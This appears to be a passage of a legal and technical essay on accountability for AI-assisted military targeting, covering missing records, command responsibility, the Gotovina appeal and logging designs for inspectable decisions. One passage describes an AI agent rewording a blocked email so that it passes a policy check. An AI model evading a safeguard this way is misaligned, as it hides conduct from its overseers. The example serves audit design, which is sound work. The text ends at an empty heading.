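On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, killing 42 people. The crew was looking for a nearby building that the Taliban had seized. The coordinates led to an open field, and the crew then chose the hospital because it roughly matched a description of the target. Equipment on the aircraft had failed during the flight, and the crew could not transmit video to headquarters.

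In April 2016, Central Command announced that 16 people, including a general, had received administrative or disciplinary penalties such as reprimands and removal from command. Nobody faced criminal charges. The military concluded that no one involved had known the building was a hospital.

Disciplinary measures can satisfy a commander's duty to punish, as the Hadžihasanović judges accepted, but whether they are enough depends on what the subordinates did. If the crew and their superiors made honest mistakes, reprimands may have been the right response. If anyone consciously ignored a serious risk that the building was civilian, that would have warranted a criminal investigation under the ICTY's recklessness standard. Médecins Sans Frontières wanted the International Fact-Finding Commission to examine the attack, but the American and Afghan governments did not give the necessary consent.

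### Investigating without the operating picture

A commander can usually fulfil the duty to investigate even if the system did not save the intelligence picture, because the courts do not demand the impossible. The commander must gather the radio traffic, imagery and testimony that remain, refer the case if necessary, and tell the investigators what is missing. A commander who refers the case but hides what is missing comes closer to knowingly setting up a sham investigation.

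If the intelligence picture cannot be reconstructed, the investigation may fail to show whether anyone committed a crime. Without a proven crime there is no case against the superior either, so both the superior and the subordinate may escape liability, unless the court can infer something from the fact that the picture is missing. Whether losing the picture is itself a breach of duty depends on how it was lost.

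| What happened to the record | The commander | Whoever set the retention rule | The state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone destroyed it after the strike | At fault if they ordered or tolerated it; otherwise must investigate the destruction too | At fault if the rule let users delete records without leaving a trace | Has probably failed to secure the evidence |
| A routine rule deleted it | At fault if they learned of the deaths in time and did not stop the deletion | At fault if the period was too short for allegations to arrive | Cannot easily blame a period that it chose |
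| The system never made it | Usually not at fault if they had no control over the system | May have had no record to retain; the fault may lie with those who specified or accepted the system | May have made an adequate investigation impossible, but no court has settled this |

Deliberate destruction is the most serious of these. Suppose an analyst hears about the patients and deletes the clinic summary the day after the strike. Many countries punish the destruction of evidence as a separate offence, so a prosecutor may not need to prove that the strike itself was a war crime. A general who finds out about the deletion and does nothing has failed to deal with a second suspected offence. The state also can no longer argue that nobody involved could have altered the decisive evidence, an argument that helped Germany in the Hanan case.

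When records are routinely deleted, a superior's fault depends largely on when they learned of the harm. If the general in the clinic case learned of the dead patients on day 1, the general had two days to have the database row copied before the automatic update. If the first report arrived on day 20, the general could have saved neither the row nor the language model, and whoever decided how long to keep them is responsible.

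A force may have good reasons to delete data quickly, such as storage costs, but investigations are slow. The federal prosecutor first asked the army for its findings on 27 November, 12 weeks after the Kunduz strike. If a seven-day deletion rule had applied to the radio recordings and nobody had secured them, they would have been deleted long before his request.

The law is least certain when the system never made a record. In the Čelebići case, the ICTY's appeals judges said that failing to set up a monitoring system may be a neglect of duty under military discipline, but does not necessarily make a commander criminally liable. They were discussing knowledge of subordinates' crimes, but their reasoning also applies to software logs. They also thought that a court may presume knowledge if a superior had the means to obtain it and deliberately refrained, which could cover a general who turned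 down a logging feature to avoid learning what the staff were doing.

The European judges made allowances for Germany, but mostly for difficulties it could not control, such as fighting around the sandbank and the removal of the bodies. A state does control whether its targeting software keeps a record. If it repeatedly uses a system that prevents investigators from establishing what commanders knew, a court applying the Hanan test would have good reason to be less forgiving. The court would have that reason even if the state argued that its duty to investigate begins after a death and does not govern equipment it bought years earlier.

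### Blame for the last person who approved

Lost records can shift blame downwards because the evidence that survives often concerns the final step. In the clinic case, the log shows which commander approved the strike. It does not contain the summary that left out the 2019 date, the setting that treated three copied labels as independent, or any complaint from an analyst about old entries. An investigator who works only from the log will be able to identify the officer who approved the attack, but not anyone who misled that officer.

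A criminal court should acquit if it cannot rule out that the screen hid the date. A disciplinary board may require less proof, and the officer has no evidence to rebut a claim that the screen showed the warning. Without the earlier records, nobody can weigh the officer's failure to ask about the date against the decisions of the people who configured the software or set the daily number of targets.

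The general may have chosen the software, and would then have an interest in an inquiry that examines only the officer's approval of the strike. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that commanders may take part in investigations of their subordinates, but objected to Klein's role in an inquiry into his own decision. By the same reasoning, a general who chose the software should not direct an inquiry into whether it misled the officer.

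### Orders for the first hours

A commander does not need to understand the software to protect the evidence. Within hours of a credible report of civilian deaths, the commander can order staff to:

- photograph the displays and settings on every workstation used for the strike, noting anything that has changed since the approval;
- suspend deletion, copy the target file before the next update, and have the contractor preserve the model, its instructions and its logs;
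- write separate accounts of what each person saw and passed on, starting with the analyst who nominated the target;
- give the material to an officer outside the chain of command that planned and approved the strike;
- report the strike and any missing records to the legal authorities, and keep a dated copy of that report.

A headquarters that is still fighting may need its workstations back quickly, so their data has to be copied first. The other steps are realistic even in a war. On the day of the 2009 Kunduz strike, for example, NATO investigators arrived by late afternoon and watched the F-15 video, and the German armed forces' chief legal officer informed a public prosecutor.

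The written accounts matter most if the system saved nothing. In the clinic case, suppose an analyst wrote that evening that the database entry dated from 2019 and that the summary on the commander's screen had left the date out. That note would be weaker evidence than a saved screen, but it could keep the approving commander from being blamed for missing a warning that never appeared.

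## Deciding a case when the record is missing

If no analyst in the clinic case had written such a note, the court would have to decide with only the approval log, the strike report and witnesses who disagree about whether the 2019 date was on the screen. The table shows what the court's main options would mean for the commander.

| Option | Result for the commander | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
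| Acquit for want of proof | Not guilty | The prosecutor must prove what the commander knew |
| Infer knowledge from circumstances | Guilty if no other reasonable explanation remains | The prosecutor must prove what the commander knew |
| Draw an adverse inference | The missing screen counts against the commander only if the commander controlled it | The prosecutor or claimant must prove the case, with the gap as extra evidence |
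| Presume fault | Guilty unless the commander can show diligence | The commander must prove diligence |
| Impose strict liability | Guilty | The prosecutor must prove the strike and what the building was, but no fault |
| Impose accessory liability | Guilty if the commander knowingly relied on dangerous software | The prosecutor must prove the contribution and the knowledge |
| Move the claim to the state | No verdict | The claimant must prove that the state broke the law |

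The presumption of innocence limits these options in a criminal court. Under article 67 of the Rome Statute, the accused must not face "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". Disciplinary proceedings and claims against a state are less restricted.

### Gotovina and the 200-metre standard

The main precedent is the ICTY's case against the Croatian general Ante Gotovina. In August 1995 he commanded the southern part of Operation Storm, an offensive to regain the Krajina, a region of Croatia that Serbs had declared a separate republic. In his order of 2 August, he told the artillery to put the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac "under artillery fire". Prosecutors read this as an order to shell whole towns. Marko Rajčić, Gotovina's chief of artillery, testified that staff had already selected military targets in the towns and that the order meant those targets.

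Target lists and firing reports could have shown which reading the gunners followed. But according to the ICTY's 2011 trial judgment, the judges had no target list drawn up for the operation, only older ones for Knin. The firing reports were incomplete and partly in code. One unit had reported firing at "Knin" without naming a target, and the judges could not tell from that report whether the unit had shelled the town at random or had written a poor report.

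The army had fired at least 900 projectiles at Knin, and the judges could locate only some of the impacts. To decide which of these were misses, they needed to know how accurate the guns were. Harry Konings, a Dutch artillery expert, said that a comparable gun firing from 14.5 kilometres could be off by up to 55 metres because of internal factors, and by another 18 to 60 metres for each external factor, such as wind. Rajčić put the error of his own guns at 70 to 75 metres in range. A third officer, who had served with the United Nations in Knin, considered a first shot within 400 metres acceptable.

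The judges set a margin of 200 metres. If a shell had landed within that distance of a military target, they accepted that the gunners had aimed at that target. In Knin, at least 50 projectiles had landed 300 to 700 metres from the nearest military target, in several parts of the town. The judges thought these were too many, too far away and too widely spread to be accidents. They found that the army had attacked the town indiscriminately. They convicted Gotovina of persecution and other crimes and sentenced him to 24 years in prison.

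In November 2012 all five appeals judges agreed that the trial judges had derived the 200-metre standard wrongly, according to the ICTY's summary of the ruling. The full judgment, *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina, Mladen Markač* (2012), gives the reasons. No witness had suggested 200 metres. Some guns had fired from as far as 27 kilometres, almost twice the distance in Konings's example. The trial judges had also used one figure for all four towns, although the firing distances differed by up to eight kilometres. The prosecution defended the figure as a presumption generous to Gotovina, but the appeals judges answered that a conclusion on such a technical subject needs evidence.

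Three of the five then found that, without an established range of error, they could not rule out that the gunners had aimed every shell at a lawful target. The gunners might have aimed the most distant shells in Knin at moving military vehicles. The trial judges had considered most of the other evidence, such as witnesses' impressions of shelling all over Knin, too ambiguous to stand alone, so the majority found that this evidence could not sustain the conviction. The majority acquitted Gotovina and his co-accused, the police commander Mladen Markač.

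The two dissenting judges objected that the majority had not replaced the 200-metre standard. SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, reports that Judge Fausto Pocar asked whether the right figure was 400 metres, 100 or zero. Judge Carmel Agius thought that on the majority's approach it would "practically be impossible to qualify any attack as indiscriminate". The majority was right to reject a figure that had no basis. Its treatment of the farthest shells is harder to accept, because none of the three witnesses had suggested an error near 700 metres, and the trial judges had found little sign of military vehicles where those shells landed. But Gotovina's lawyers said that only 13 of the known impacts were more than 400 metres from a target, and the prosecution did not contest this.

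### The missing artillery documents

Prosecutors had been asking Croatia for the artillery documents since 2007. According to SENSE, the judges told Croatia in September 2008 to search harder for some 370 military documents, which the prosecution alleged had been "taken away or hidden" in an operation by Croatian intelligence. SENSE's *'Accountancy Hearing' About Artillery Documents* reports that 63 were still outstanding in December 2009. Croatia argued that many of them had never existed.

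The judges ruled on the matter in the ICTY's *Decision on Prosecution's Application for an Order Pursuant to Rule 54 bis* (2010). The prosecution did not have to prove that a document existed, only to make a reasonable effort to show that it did. But the judges saw no point in ordering Croatia to produce something unless they were sufficiently certain that someone had created it, that it still existed and that Croatia could find it. They considered it likely that four artillery commanders had each made a working map. Croatia's inquiries produced these accounts of what happened next:

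- a witness said that the first map had been destroyed;
- a member of the second unit said that someone had burned its map;
- the third went to an officer who had since died;
- the fourth may have been among papers that the unit handed over in 2003 or left behind in a barracks.

After two years of litigation, the judges refused to order production. They credited Croatia with substantial efforts and reached no conclusion about the alleged concealment.

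The prosecution expected the missing papers to show indiscriminate fire, while the defence later claimed they could prove that the army had shelled only military targets, according to SENSE. Before the appeal, Gotovina's lawyers asked the tribunal to order the United Nations to search for the papers, as tportal's *Gotovina's lawyers ask that UN be ordered to produce artillery logs* (2011) reported. They had also sought an order for a missing log-book of the European monitors in Knin, but did not get one.

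The trial judges did not automatically assume that the missing papers were incriminating. In Benkovac, shells hit a firemen's hall at least 500 metres from any target that Rajčić had identified. Because there were no target lists or firing reports, the judges accepted that the army might have deliberately fired at the hall as a lawful target, since it housed defence offices.

### Acquittal and inference from circumstances

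Courts often convict without direct proof of what the accused knew. Judges may infer both an order and the mental element behind it, according to *Circumstantial evidence* in the case-law database of the IRMCT, the body that took over the tribunals' remaining work. But under the rulings in the IRMCT's *Proof by inference*, an inference that supports a conviction must be the only reasonable one.

A long campaign gives judges more evidence than a single strike. According to the IRMCT's *Inference of intent*, the appeals judges in the case of the Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladić held in 2021 that intent to terrorise civilians may be inferred from the nature, manner, timing and duration of the violence. Even a commander's own words may be ambiguous. At a planning meeting, Gotovina said that if ordered to strike Knin, his forces would destroy it in a few hours. The appeals majority thought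 he might have been describing what his artillery could do rather than what he planned.

In the clinic case, the best circumstantial evidence would be something that shows the commander paid attention to this building, such as a chat message asking how old the entry is. The four minutes between the summary's appearance and the approval are weaker evidence. A court would repeat the 200-metre mistake if it made a rule that four minutes is too short to weigh a strike properly, based only on a judge's intuition. It would first need evidence, perhaps from tests with trained officers, of how long it takes to read and question such a summary.

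If the circumstances allow an innocent explanation, the criminal court must acquit. This protects a commander whose screen hid the date and whose only proof was lost when a contractor replaced the software. An acquittal still leaves open disciplinary action and a claim against the state.

The objection to acquittal is that it rewards bad record-keeping, because a force that stores nothing protects its commanders from prosecution better than one that stores everything. Agius made the same complaint about artillery. The objection is a good reason to punish people who destroy records or deploy systems that keep none, but not to convict someone of a war crime when the evidence leaves their guilt in doubt.

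### What a missing record proves

An adverse inference treats missing evidence as unfavourable to the party that should have produced it. Such inferences are common in international commercial arbitration, where private tribunals settle business disputes. Under the rules many tribunals use, if a party fails to produce a document and gives no satisfactory explanation, the tribunal may infer that the document would have harmed that party. Mondaq, a legal publisher, describes a 2017 decision in which a Paris court endorsed an award that relied partly on an adverse inference. These inferences pressure parties to hand over documents, and they let a claimant prove a case that would otherwise fail because the other side holds the evidence.

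Criminal courts have much less freedom. The IRMCT's *Testimony by the defendant* records that in the 2001 Čelebići appeal, the ICTY's judges found an absolute prohibition on considering an accused's silence when deciding guilt. A missing file is different from silence, and proof that a commander personally deleted a summary after hearing about the dead patients would be legitimate evidence of a guilty mind. But if the prosecution can show only that the summary is gone, treating that as proof of guilt would in effect require the accused to produce it.

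A constructed calculation shows how much a gap is worth. Suppose the other evidence suggests a 30% chance that a commander ignored a warning. Suppose also that records are missing in 60% of the cases in which commanders ignored one, partly because people delete what might incriminate them, and in 20% of the other cases, because of faults and routine deletion. Out of 100 such cases:

- commanders who ignored a warning, with the record missing: 30 × 0.6 = 18
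- commanders who did not, with the record missing: 70 × 0.2 = 14
- share of missing-record cases in which the commander ignored a warning: 18 ÷ (18 + 14) = 56%

The missing record has raised the chance that the commander did wrong from 30% to 56%. That may be enough for a civil court that asks what is more likely than not. It is far too little for a criminal court, since 14 of the 32 commanders with missing records did nothing wrong. The law puts no number on reasonable doubt, but if a court required 95%, the missing record would be enough only if the system accidentally lost records in no more than about one in 74 innocent cases.

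Now suppose the system records nothing for anyone. All 100 records are missing and 30 of the commanders ignored a warning, so the chance that any one of them did is still 30%, and the missing record is not evidence either way. The same is true if a contractor's software deletes every file after seven days, because it does so whether or not the commander is guilty.

Nobody has measured the 60% and the 20% for any real targeting system. A court that assumed them would have no better basis than the trial judges had for the 200-metre figure. A force that is supposed to log every approval can at least count how often a log is missing and find out why.

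An adverse inference therefore requires a prior duty to record. Without one, it may not be clear that anything is missing. Much of the argument about the Croatian papers concerned reports that may never have been due. Prosecutors relied on Rajčić's statement that artillery groups had to report twice a day. They stopped seeking three reports after Croatia explained that one group had reported only once a day. The commander of another group said he had kept notes and reported orally, and had seen no need for written reports. A clear rule requiring a written report after every mission would have settled much of the argument.

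The person against whom the inference is drawn must also have had the duty and the means to fulfil it. If a contractor controlled the log in the clinic case, the loss of the log is weak evidence against the commander. It may be stronger evidence against the state, which chose the contractor and signed the contract.

### Presuming fault unless the commander shows diligence

Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, proposes a "rebuttable presumption of recklessness" for commanders who authorise high-risk decision-support systems or fail to prevent their use. Cho argues that the opacity and bias of such software make proof difficult, and that the burden should shift to those with superior responsibility. Fault would still matter, because commanders could avoid liability by demonstrating due diligence in deploying the system.

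The proposal would give commanders a strong reason to demand test results, ask how old the data is and insist on proper logs, since they might need them for their own defence. It also puts the burden on the commander, who usually knows far more about the headquarters than an outside prosecutor does.

At the International Criminal Court, requiring a commander to demonstrate diligence would conflict directly with article 67 of the Rome Statute, because it would place an onus of rebuttal on the accused, whatever the practical reasons for it. Even with this requirement, the court might not convict, because the Statute probably requires more than recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians. The states parties would have to change both the burden of proof and the mental element.

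The presumption is also most dangerous when records are missing. In the calculation, 14 commanders had not ignored any warning, but each would have to prove diligence without the file that might show it. In the clinic case, a commander who saw no date and had asked the right questions in a chat could be convicted because someone else's retention setting led the system to delete that chat.

Where national law allows it, a narrower presumption could work in disciplinary cases. A force could require an officer who approves a strike to keep the target file, and presume carelessness if the officer controlled the file and cannot explain its loss. The officer would face a reprimand or loss of command rather than a conviction for a war crime.

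### Strict liability and accessory liability

Strict liability would make the lost summary irrelevant. The prosecutor would have to prove only that the commander approved the strike and that the building was a clinic. Scharf and Bazzy discuss a version by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake, who rely on the ICTY's doctrine of joint criminal enterprise. The extended form of this doctrine makes members of a group with a common criminal plan liable for further crimes that were a foreseeable result of it. Williams and Westlake argue that taking part in an AI-assisted military system should be enough for liability, whatever the individual intended.

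Scharf and Bazzy reply that even the extended form requires the crime to have been foreseeable, so it is no precedent for liability without fault. The doctrine is also contested. The tribunal for Khmer Rouge crimes in Cambodia held that customary law had not recognised the extended form by 1975, and the Rome Statute does not mention it. It can reach far, as when the judges at Gotovina's trial used it to convict him of murders and plunder by others. Scharf and Bazzy also say that true strict liability would need a new treaty and an amended Statute. Governments are reluctant to accept new limits on their forces, and some experts fear that reopening the Geneva Conventions would weaken them.

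Under strict criminal liability, the prosecution would still bear the burden of proof, but it would no longer have to prove fault. The court could then imprison a commander who had made every feasible check, and the presumption of innocence offers little protection if the absence of fault is no defence. Strict liability is much more attractive as a rule for compensation. A state that gains speed from targeting software could reasonably pay compensation for every civilian the software helps it kill by mistake.

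Scharf and Bazzy instead propose accessory liability for people who knowingly deploy or rely on risky software. It would require that the person was aware of a substantial risk and decided to go ahead. They think this would remove the incentive for developers and commanders to stay ignorant of how their systems work, because liability would depend on the person's knowing contribution rather than on exactly how the software arrived at a target.

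This idea has an advantage when records are missing, because evidence of what someone knew about the software comes from test reports, contracts and complaints, which may survive long after the picture on the screen is lost. The prosecution also keeps the burden of proof, so the idea is easier to reconcile with the presumption of innocence than Cho's.

But accessory liability still requires a crime, as Katanga showed, and under article 25 of the Rome Statute the contributor must at least know that the group intends to commit it. The prosecutor would therefore have to prove what the people in the targeting cell intended, and the missing screen would again be crucial evidence. Scharf and Bazzy would also extend liability to people who "should have known" that their contribution helped a system to bypass legal safeguards. That standard is closer to negligence, and it gives up much of what made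 the proposal easier to defend.

### Moving the claim to the state

A claim against the state avoids most of these problems because nobody risks prison and the presumption of innocence does not apply. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that military AI raises no unique difficulty for the law of state responsibility, since the state stays responsible through the commander who authorises the use of force. She locates the real weakness in the law's uncertainty about honest mistakes. If a reasonable mistake about a target is not a violation, the claimant still has to show that the mistake was unreasonable, and may need the missing record to do so.

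But an adverse inference is fairer here than in a criminal trial, because the state usually controlled the record. Human rights courts can also hold a state liable when the central facts remain unproven. The Gotovina trial judgment recounts that in 1998 the European Court of Human Rights refused to find that Turkey had violated the right to life of a missing man last seen in the hands of soldiers, because it had no concrete evidence of his fate. In later cases the court found violations of that right where a state had failed to investigate a disappearance in life-threatening circumstances, even without proof that the state had caused it.

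Missing records can also have political consequences for states. Several members of the European Union blocked part of Croatia's membership talks because the tribunal's prosecutor was dissatisfied with the search for the artillery documents, according to tportal's *ICTY rejects prosecution motion re. artillery logs* (2010). That part of the talks opened in June 2010, after he submitted a new report. The pressure fell on the government that ran the archives, and it did not require anyone to assume that Gotovina was guilty.

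State responsibility has serious drawbacks as a substitute for a trial. Victims need a court that will hear them, but courts generally refuse to judge a foreign state's military operations. Compensation comes from taxpayers, and the officer who ignored a warning may keep their command. Pacholska treats individual and state responsibility as complementary, so a payment should not end the search for the person at fault.

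In the clinic case, though, the missing record of what the screen showed matters much less if the families bring a claim against the state. Suppose they can show that the database entry dated from 2019 and that staff could have obtained a newer image before the strike. Either the screen showed the date and the commander failed to act on it, or the force had given the commander a system that did not display it. The state is responsible for both failures, so the families do not have to prove which one occurred.

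## Specifying the record that responsibility requires

The families in the clinic case can claim compensation without knowing what was on the commander's screen, but a criminal court or disciplinary board needs to know this to judge the commander fairly. Anyone who designs or buys a targeting system can use the questions those bodies will ask to decide what the system must record. The aim is inspectability, which means that an outsider can later establish what the system showed, on what basis, and what people did with it.

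### From legal questions to data

The last column of the table matters as much as the others, because a file that only the contractor's engineers can open is of little use to a prosecutor or the accused.

| Legal question | Fact needed | Data to keep | Who must be able to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person who gave the order know the target was civilian? | What the screen showed and what colleagues said | Displayed text and images, voice and chat messages | Investigators, prosecutors and the accused's lawyers |
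| Did that person consciously take a risk? | Which warnings and objections reached them, and how they responded | Warnings opened, dismissed or suppressed; objections; time spent on each page | Investigators, prosecutors and the accused's lawyers |
| Was the belief reasonable? | How old, reliable and independent the evidence was | Source and age of each item, links between copied items, confidence as shown | The same people, with a technical expert |
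| Were further checks feasible? | What else staff could have consulted, and how long they had | Queries made, unopened documents, lower-ranked alternatives, available sensors, last moment for recall | Investigators and military lawyers |
| Why was the picture wrong? | Which step caused the error, and who controlled it | Model version, settings, instructions, retrieved documents, random draws | Investigators, with engineers independent of the contractor |
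| Who gave the order, and who had effective control? | Names and powers at each step | Name of the approver; nominations, refusals and changes of settings, each with a name | Investigators and prosecutors |
| Did a superior have reason to know of crimes? | Which reports reached the superior, and when | Delivery and opening times of test results, complaints and damage assessments | Investigators outside the superior's chain of command |
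| Did the superior investigate and punish? | When the superior learned of the harm, and what followed | Preservation orders, referrals and deletions, with dates | Prosecutors, and any court hearing a claim against the state |

One missing field can make the rest of the record useless for a particular question. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rules that a computer can check. If a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can tell from the log whether staff complied, however many entries there are. For example, if a force requires a new image whenever a database entry is more than a year old, a log without verification dates cannot reveal a breach, even if it records every click.

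Ordinary approval logs are especially poor at recording the options that nobody chose. *Brain API* (2026), which describes control software for AI agents, compares its decision records with the logs of conventional software that accepts or rejects one request at a time. An auditor could answer all six test questions from a decision record but only two from a log. The developers of the new design set the questions, which favours it, but the gap is real because software that receives a single proposal has no alternatives to log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also asks developers to log the plans an AI agent rejected. For a strike, this means keeping the lower-ranked options with their estimates of civilian harm.

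Nobody can list in advance everything that will be relevant. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) proposes recording the state of the world at each decision point, the options considered, the reasons and the results. It acknowledges that the person giving an account and the person demanding it may disagree about what is relevant. It is therefore safer to keep the information the commander could have opened as well as what they did open. An article for the Lieber Institute points out that systems such as Maven change what information counts as "available".

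### A snapshot at the moment of approval

A decision snapshot is a sealed copy of the operating picture, its sources and the software versions, taken at the moment of approval. It would work like this:

1. When the commander presses "approve", the system copies the screen of everyone taking part in the decision, both as an image and as text.
2. It lists every item behind those screens, including unopened panels and any warning that a filter suppressed.
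3. It adds each user's access rights, filters and map view, the software versions, and the names of those involved.
4. It calculates a hash of the whole package, which the commander signs electronically.
5. It saves the package and only then sends the order to the aircrew.
6. It sends the hash to a custodian outside the unit.

The system should take another snapshot before the release of each further missile, and if new information arrives before impact. Assaad and Dorsey want systems to be auditable at every stage of targeting, so smaller snapshots at nomination and validation would also help. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) adds that software should create a record when an event happens instead of reconstructing it at the end of the process.

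The snapshot must contain either copies of the data or links to versions that nobody can change. A link to a live database would show an investigator today's entry, which may have changed since the snapshot. *Faramesh* (2026), another design for controlling AI agents, requires that a record can be replayed without outside data. *DNative-Twin* (2026) ties each record to a software version and a cut-off time for the data.

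Individual screens matter because military displays hide some information until a user asks for it. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) includes a sketch of a submarine display on which software cannot classify a boat as military or civilian. A warning prompts the user to help. A second view highlights the parts of the image that influenced the software and shows that it wrongly treated a fishing boat's harpoon as a sign of a military vessel. An officer who never opened that view would not know about the error, and a snapshot that did not record which view was open could wrongly suggest that they did.

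A snapshot of the screen cannot prove that the commander looked at everything on it, or that any of it was true. It also would not show a warning that the commander closed two minutes earlier, so the system should keep a recording of the preceding minutes too.

### Databases that keep two times

A bitemporal database records two periods for each row: when the fact was true in the world and when the database treated the row as current. When someone corrects an entry, the database adds a row instead of overwriting the old one.

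Suppose the clinic had been a weapons store from 2017 until 2022, and that the update on day 3 corrects the label. The database would then contain these rows:

| Label | When the building had this use | When the database held this row |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons store | 2017 onwards | 2019 until day 3 |
| Weapons store | 2017 to 2022 | Day 3 onwards |
| Clinic | 2022 onwards | Day 3 onwards |

An investigator can ask what the database held at 14:06 on day 0 and get "weapons store", or ask what the building was at that time, according to present knowledge, and get "clinic". The date of the last verification needs its own field, because a clerk may enter a report years after anyone visited the building.

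Such a database can prove what information the force held at a given time, which matters for precautions and state responsibility, but not that the information appeared on anyone's screen. Its dates are only as accurate as the people who entered them.

### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph is a diagram of where each item came from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a general model called PROV in 2013. Its three kinds of element are entities, such as a report or a map marker; activities, such as copying or summarising; and agents, the people, organisations or programs responsible. Links show which activity produced an entity, which earlier entities that activity used, and which agent carried it out.

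In the clinic case, a link would run from the sentence in the intelligence report to the map marker, and another from the marker to the database entry. Software could follow these links before the strike as well as after it, find that all three indicators came from one entry, and calculate 50% instead of 94%.

A graph cannot prove that two sources are independent. If an analyst reads the marker and types "weapons store" into a report without citing the marker, the graph shows the marker and the report as separate sources. The software should treat an item with no recorded origin as possibly copied and label it that way on screen. The graph also doesn't show whether the original report was right.

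### Models, settings and random draws

A version registry lists which model, instructions, thresholds and software were running at each moment, who approved them, and where copies are kept. The design by Ojewale and colleagues logs these changes alongside human decisions, including waivers, in which a named person permits a departure from the normal checks and gives a reason. An investigator can use a waiver to identify who permitted the departure, even if that person was far from the strike.

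The registry should trace the software back to its suppliers and training data. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) describes a hypothetical targeting programme without these links. After a failure, its staff may be unable to tell whether the cause was an attack on the code, corrupted training data, a compromised model or an untrustworthy component.

To explain an error in a system with several steps, investigators may also need the random draws the system made at the time. Mahale (2026) demonstrates this in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* with a constructed chain of four steps, two of which do nothing. Of the other two, one retrieves a fact, the later one copies it correctly nine times in ten, and the result depends equally on both.

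To find out what caused a result, an investigator can change one step and rerun everything after it. In Mahale's example, if the rerun uses fresh random draws, a step that does nothing appears to matter exactly as much as the retrieval step. If it reuses the original draws, steps that do nothing correctly show no effect, but on about one run in ten the retrieval step also shows none, because its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancel out. An investigator can recognise this cancellation only if the system kept the draws. Mahale has not tested the method on a working system, but the example is a good reason not to rule out a component as a cause because one rerun showed no effect.

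A registry can prove which version someone approved for use, but it can prove that a particular server ran that version only if the server also reports the hash of the model it loaded. The registry also cannot make a rerun match the original text.

### Logs of what people did

A log of human actions should include searches, pages opened, warnings dismissed, changes to the target file, refusals and objections. It should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that tries to send an email. A policy check stops it, and the agent changes the text and gets human approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, a reviewer cannot tell a normal message from an evasion of the rules. The same problem arises when a legal adviser refuses a target and staff resubmit it with a different label.

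The record must distinguish default values from chosen ones. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which the software supplied a default label whenever it could not find a valid decision in a model's answer. The saved records did not distinguish these defaults from real decisions. If a targeting form defaults to "no civilians present," the log must show whether an analyst selected that value or left the default unchanged.

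Speech is better evidence of understanding than a log of clicks, which cannot prove that a person understood a page. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes a hypothetical commander with 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's software has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. It suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and any warning about the origin of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each one by name before authorising the strike. A recording would prove that the commander heard the warning and responded. The operator should also read out when someone last verified the target. Even if the exchange became a ritual and proved little about what the commander thought, the recording would still prove what the operator told them.

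The record needs to protect people who object as well as store their objections. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which concerns decisions at AI companies, would give an outside supervisor the names of people who challenged a decision but withhold them from the public, so that junior staff can object without suffering for it. The record would also name anyone who overrode a warning. In an armed force, the custodian could act as the supervisor, although the accused's lawyers may need to question the person who objected.

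### Protecting the record from changes

Nian and colleagues rank protection against alteration on four levels: none, a log that only accepts additions, a hash chain, and entries with digital signatures. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends partly on the hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one used in the next entry. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the entry's exact content. Targeting records need the highest level because several people with access may have a reason to change them.

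A chain alone cannot prove that the log is complete. If someone deletes the last 50 entries, the rest still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that watch a shared screen, acknowledges that its check accepts even an empty log. Ojewale and colleagues say that rechecking a chain reveals whether anyone has cut it short, but this works only if someone else holds the latest hash. The unit should send that hash to the custodian every few minutes and number the log entries so that gaps are visible.

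*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) examines when software can truthfully report that a record exists. If a system releases a decision before writing the record, a crash in between leaves no record of the decision. Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt stating whether the record has reached permanent storage. A commander who keeps the receipt can later challenge the force to produce the matching record.

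A signed record can still be false. Beshane notes that his prototype cannot prove that a model ran as described, and that it does not check the user names or times it receives. Someone who controls the signing key can keep two versions of the record and show them to different people, or leave out entries before the system seals them.

The custodian should therefore be outside the chain of command that planned and approved the strike. An inspector general or military prosecutor could hold the archive and log everyone who reads a file, with neither the commander nor the contractor holding a deletion key. This arrangement protects records only after they reach the archive, and it does not guarantee publication. If the custodian and the commander answer to the same minister, an outside court may still have to order the archive's release.

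### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Most of these mechanisms document a decision after someone has taken it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that also checks authority beforehand. In its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a registry would tie every AI system to a responsible person or organisation. Officers would write orders, rules of engagement and mission plans partly in a form that a computer can apply. Before each act, a component called the legal interlock would allow it, refuse it or refer it to a named commander. Some kinds of attack would require the agreement of several officers.

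The architecture's log contains the verdict, the version of the rules and a hash of the input. After civilian deaths, an inquiry should be able to establish who authorised the attack, under which orders and on what data. This would give a very good answer to the question in the table about who gave the order, and an investigator could see whether someone had exceeded their authority.

It would be less useful for answering questions about what a commander knew. A hash can confirm that a saved file is the original, but nobody can recreate the file from its hash. AULA's fuller "black box" recording is optional, so a force that wanted to know what a commander saw would have to switch it on and include the display in the recording.

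The interlock can also refuse intelligence data whose origin or hash fails a check, but the clinic's entry would probably pass because it came from a genuine database and nobody had tampered with it. The entry was out of date, so to stop the strike, someone would need to write a rule that refuses old entries. Blycha and colleagues designed the architecture mainly for agents that act by themselves, and they list testing it in practice among the open questions.

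### Testing the record before use

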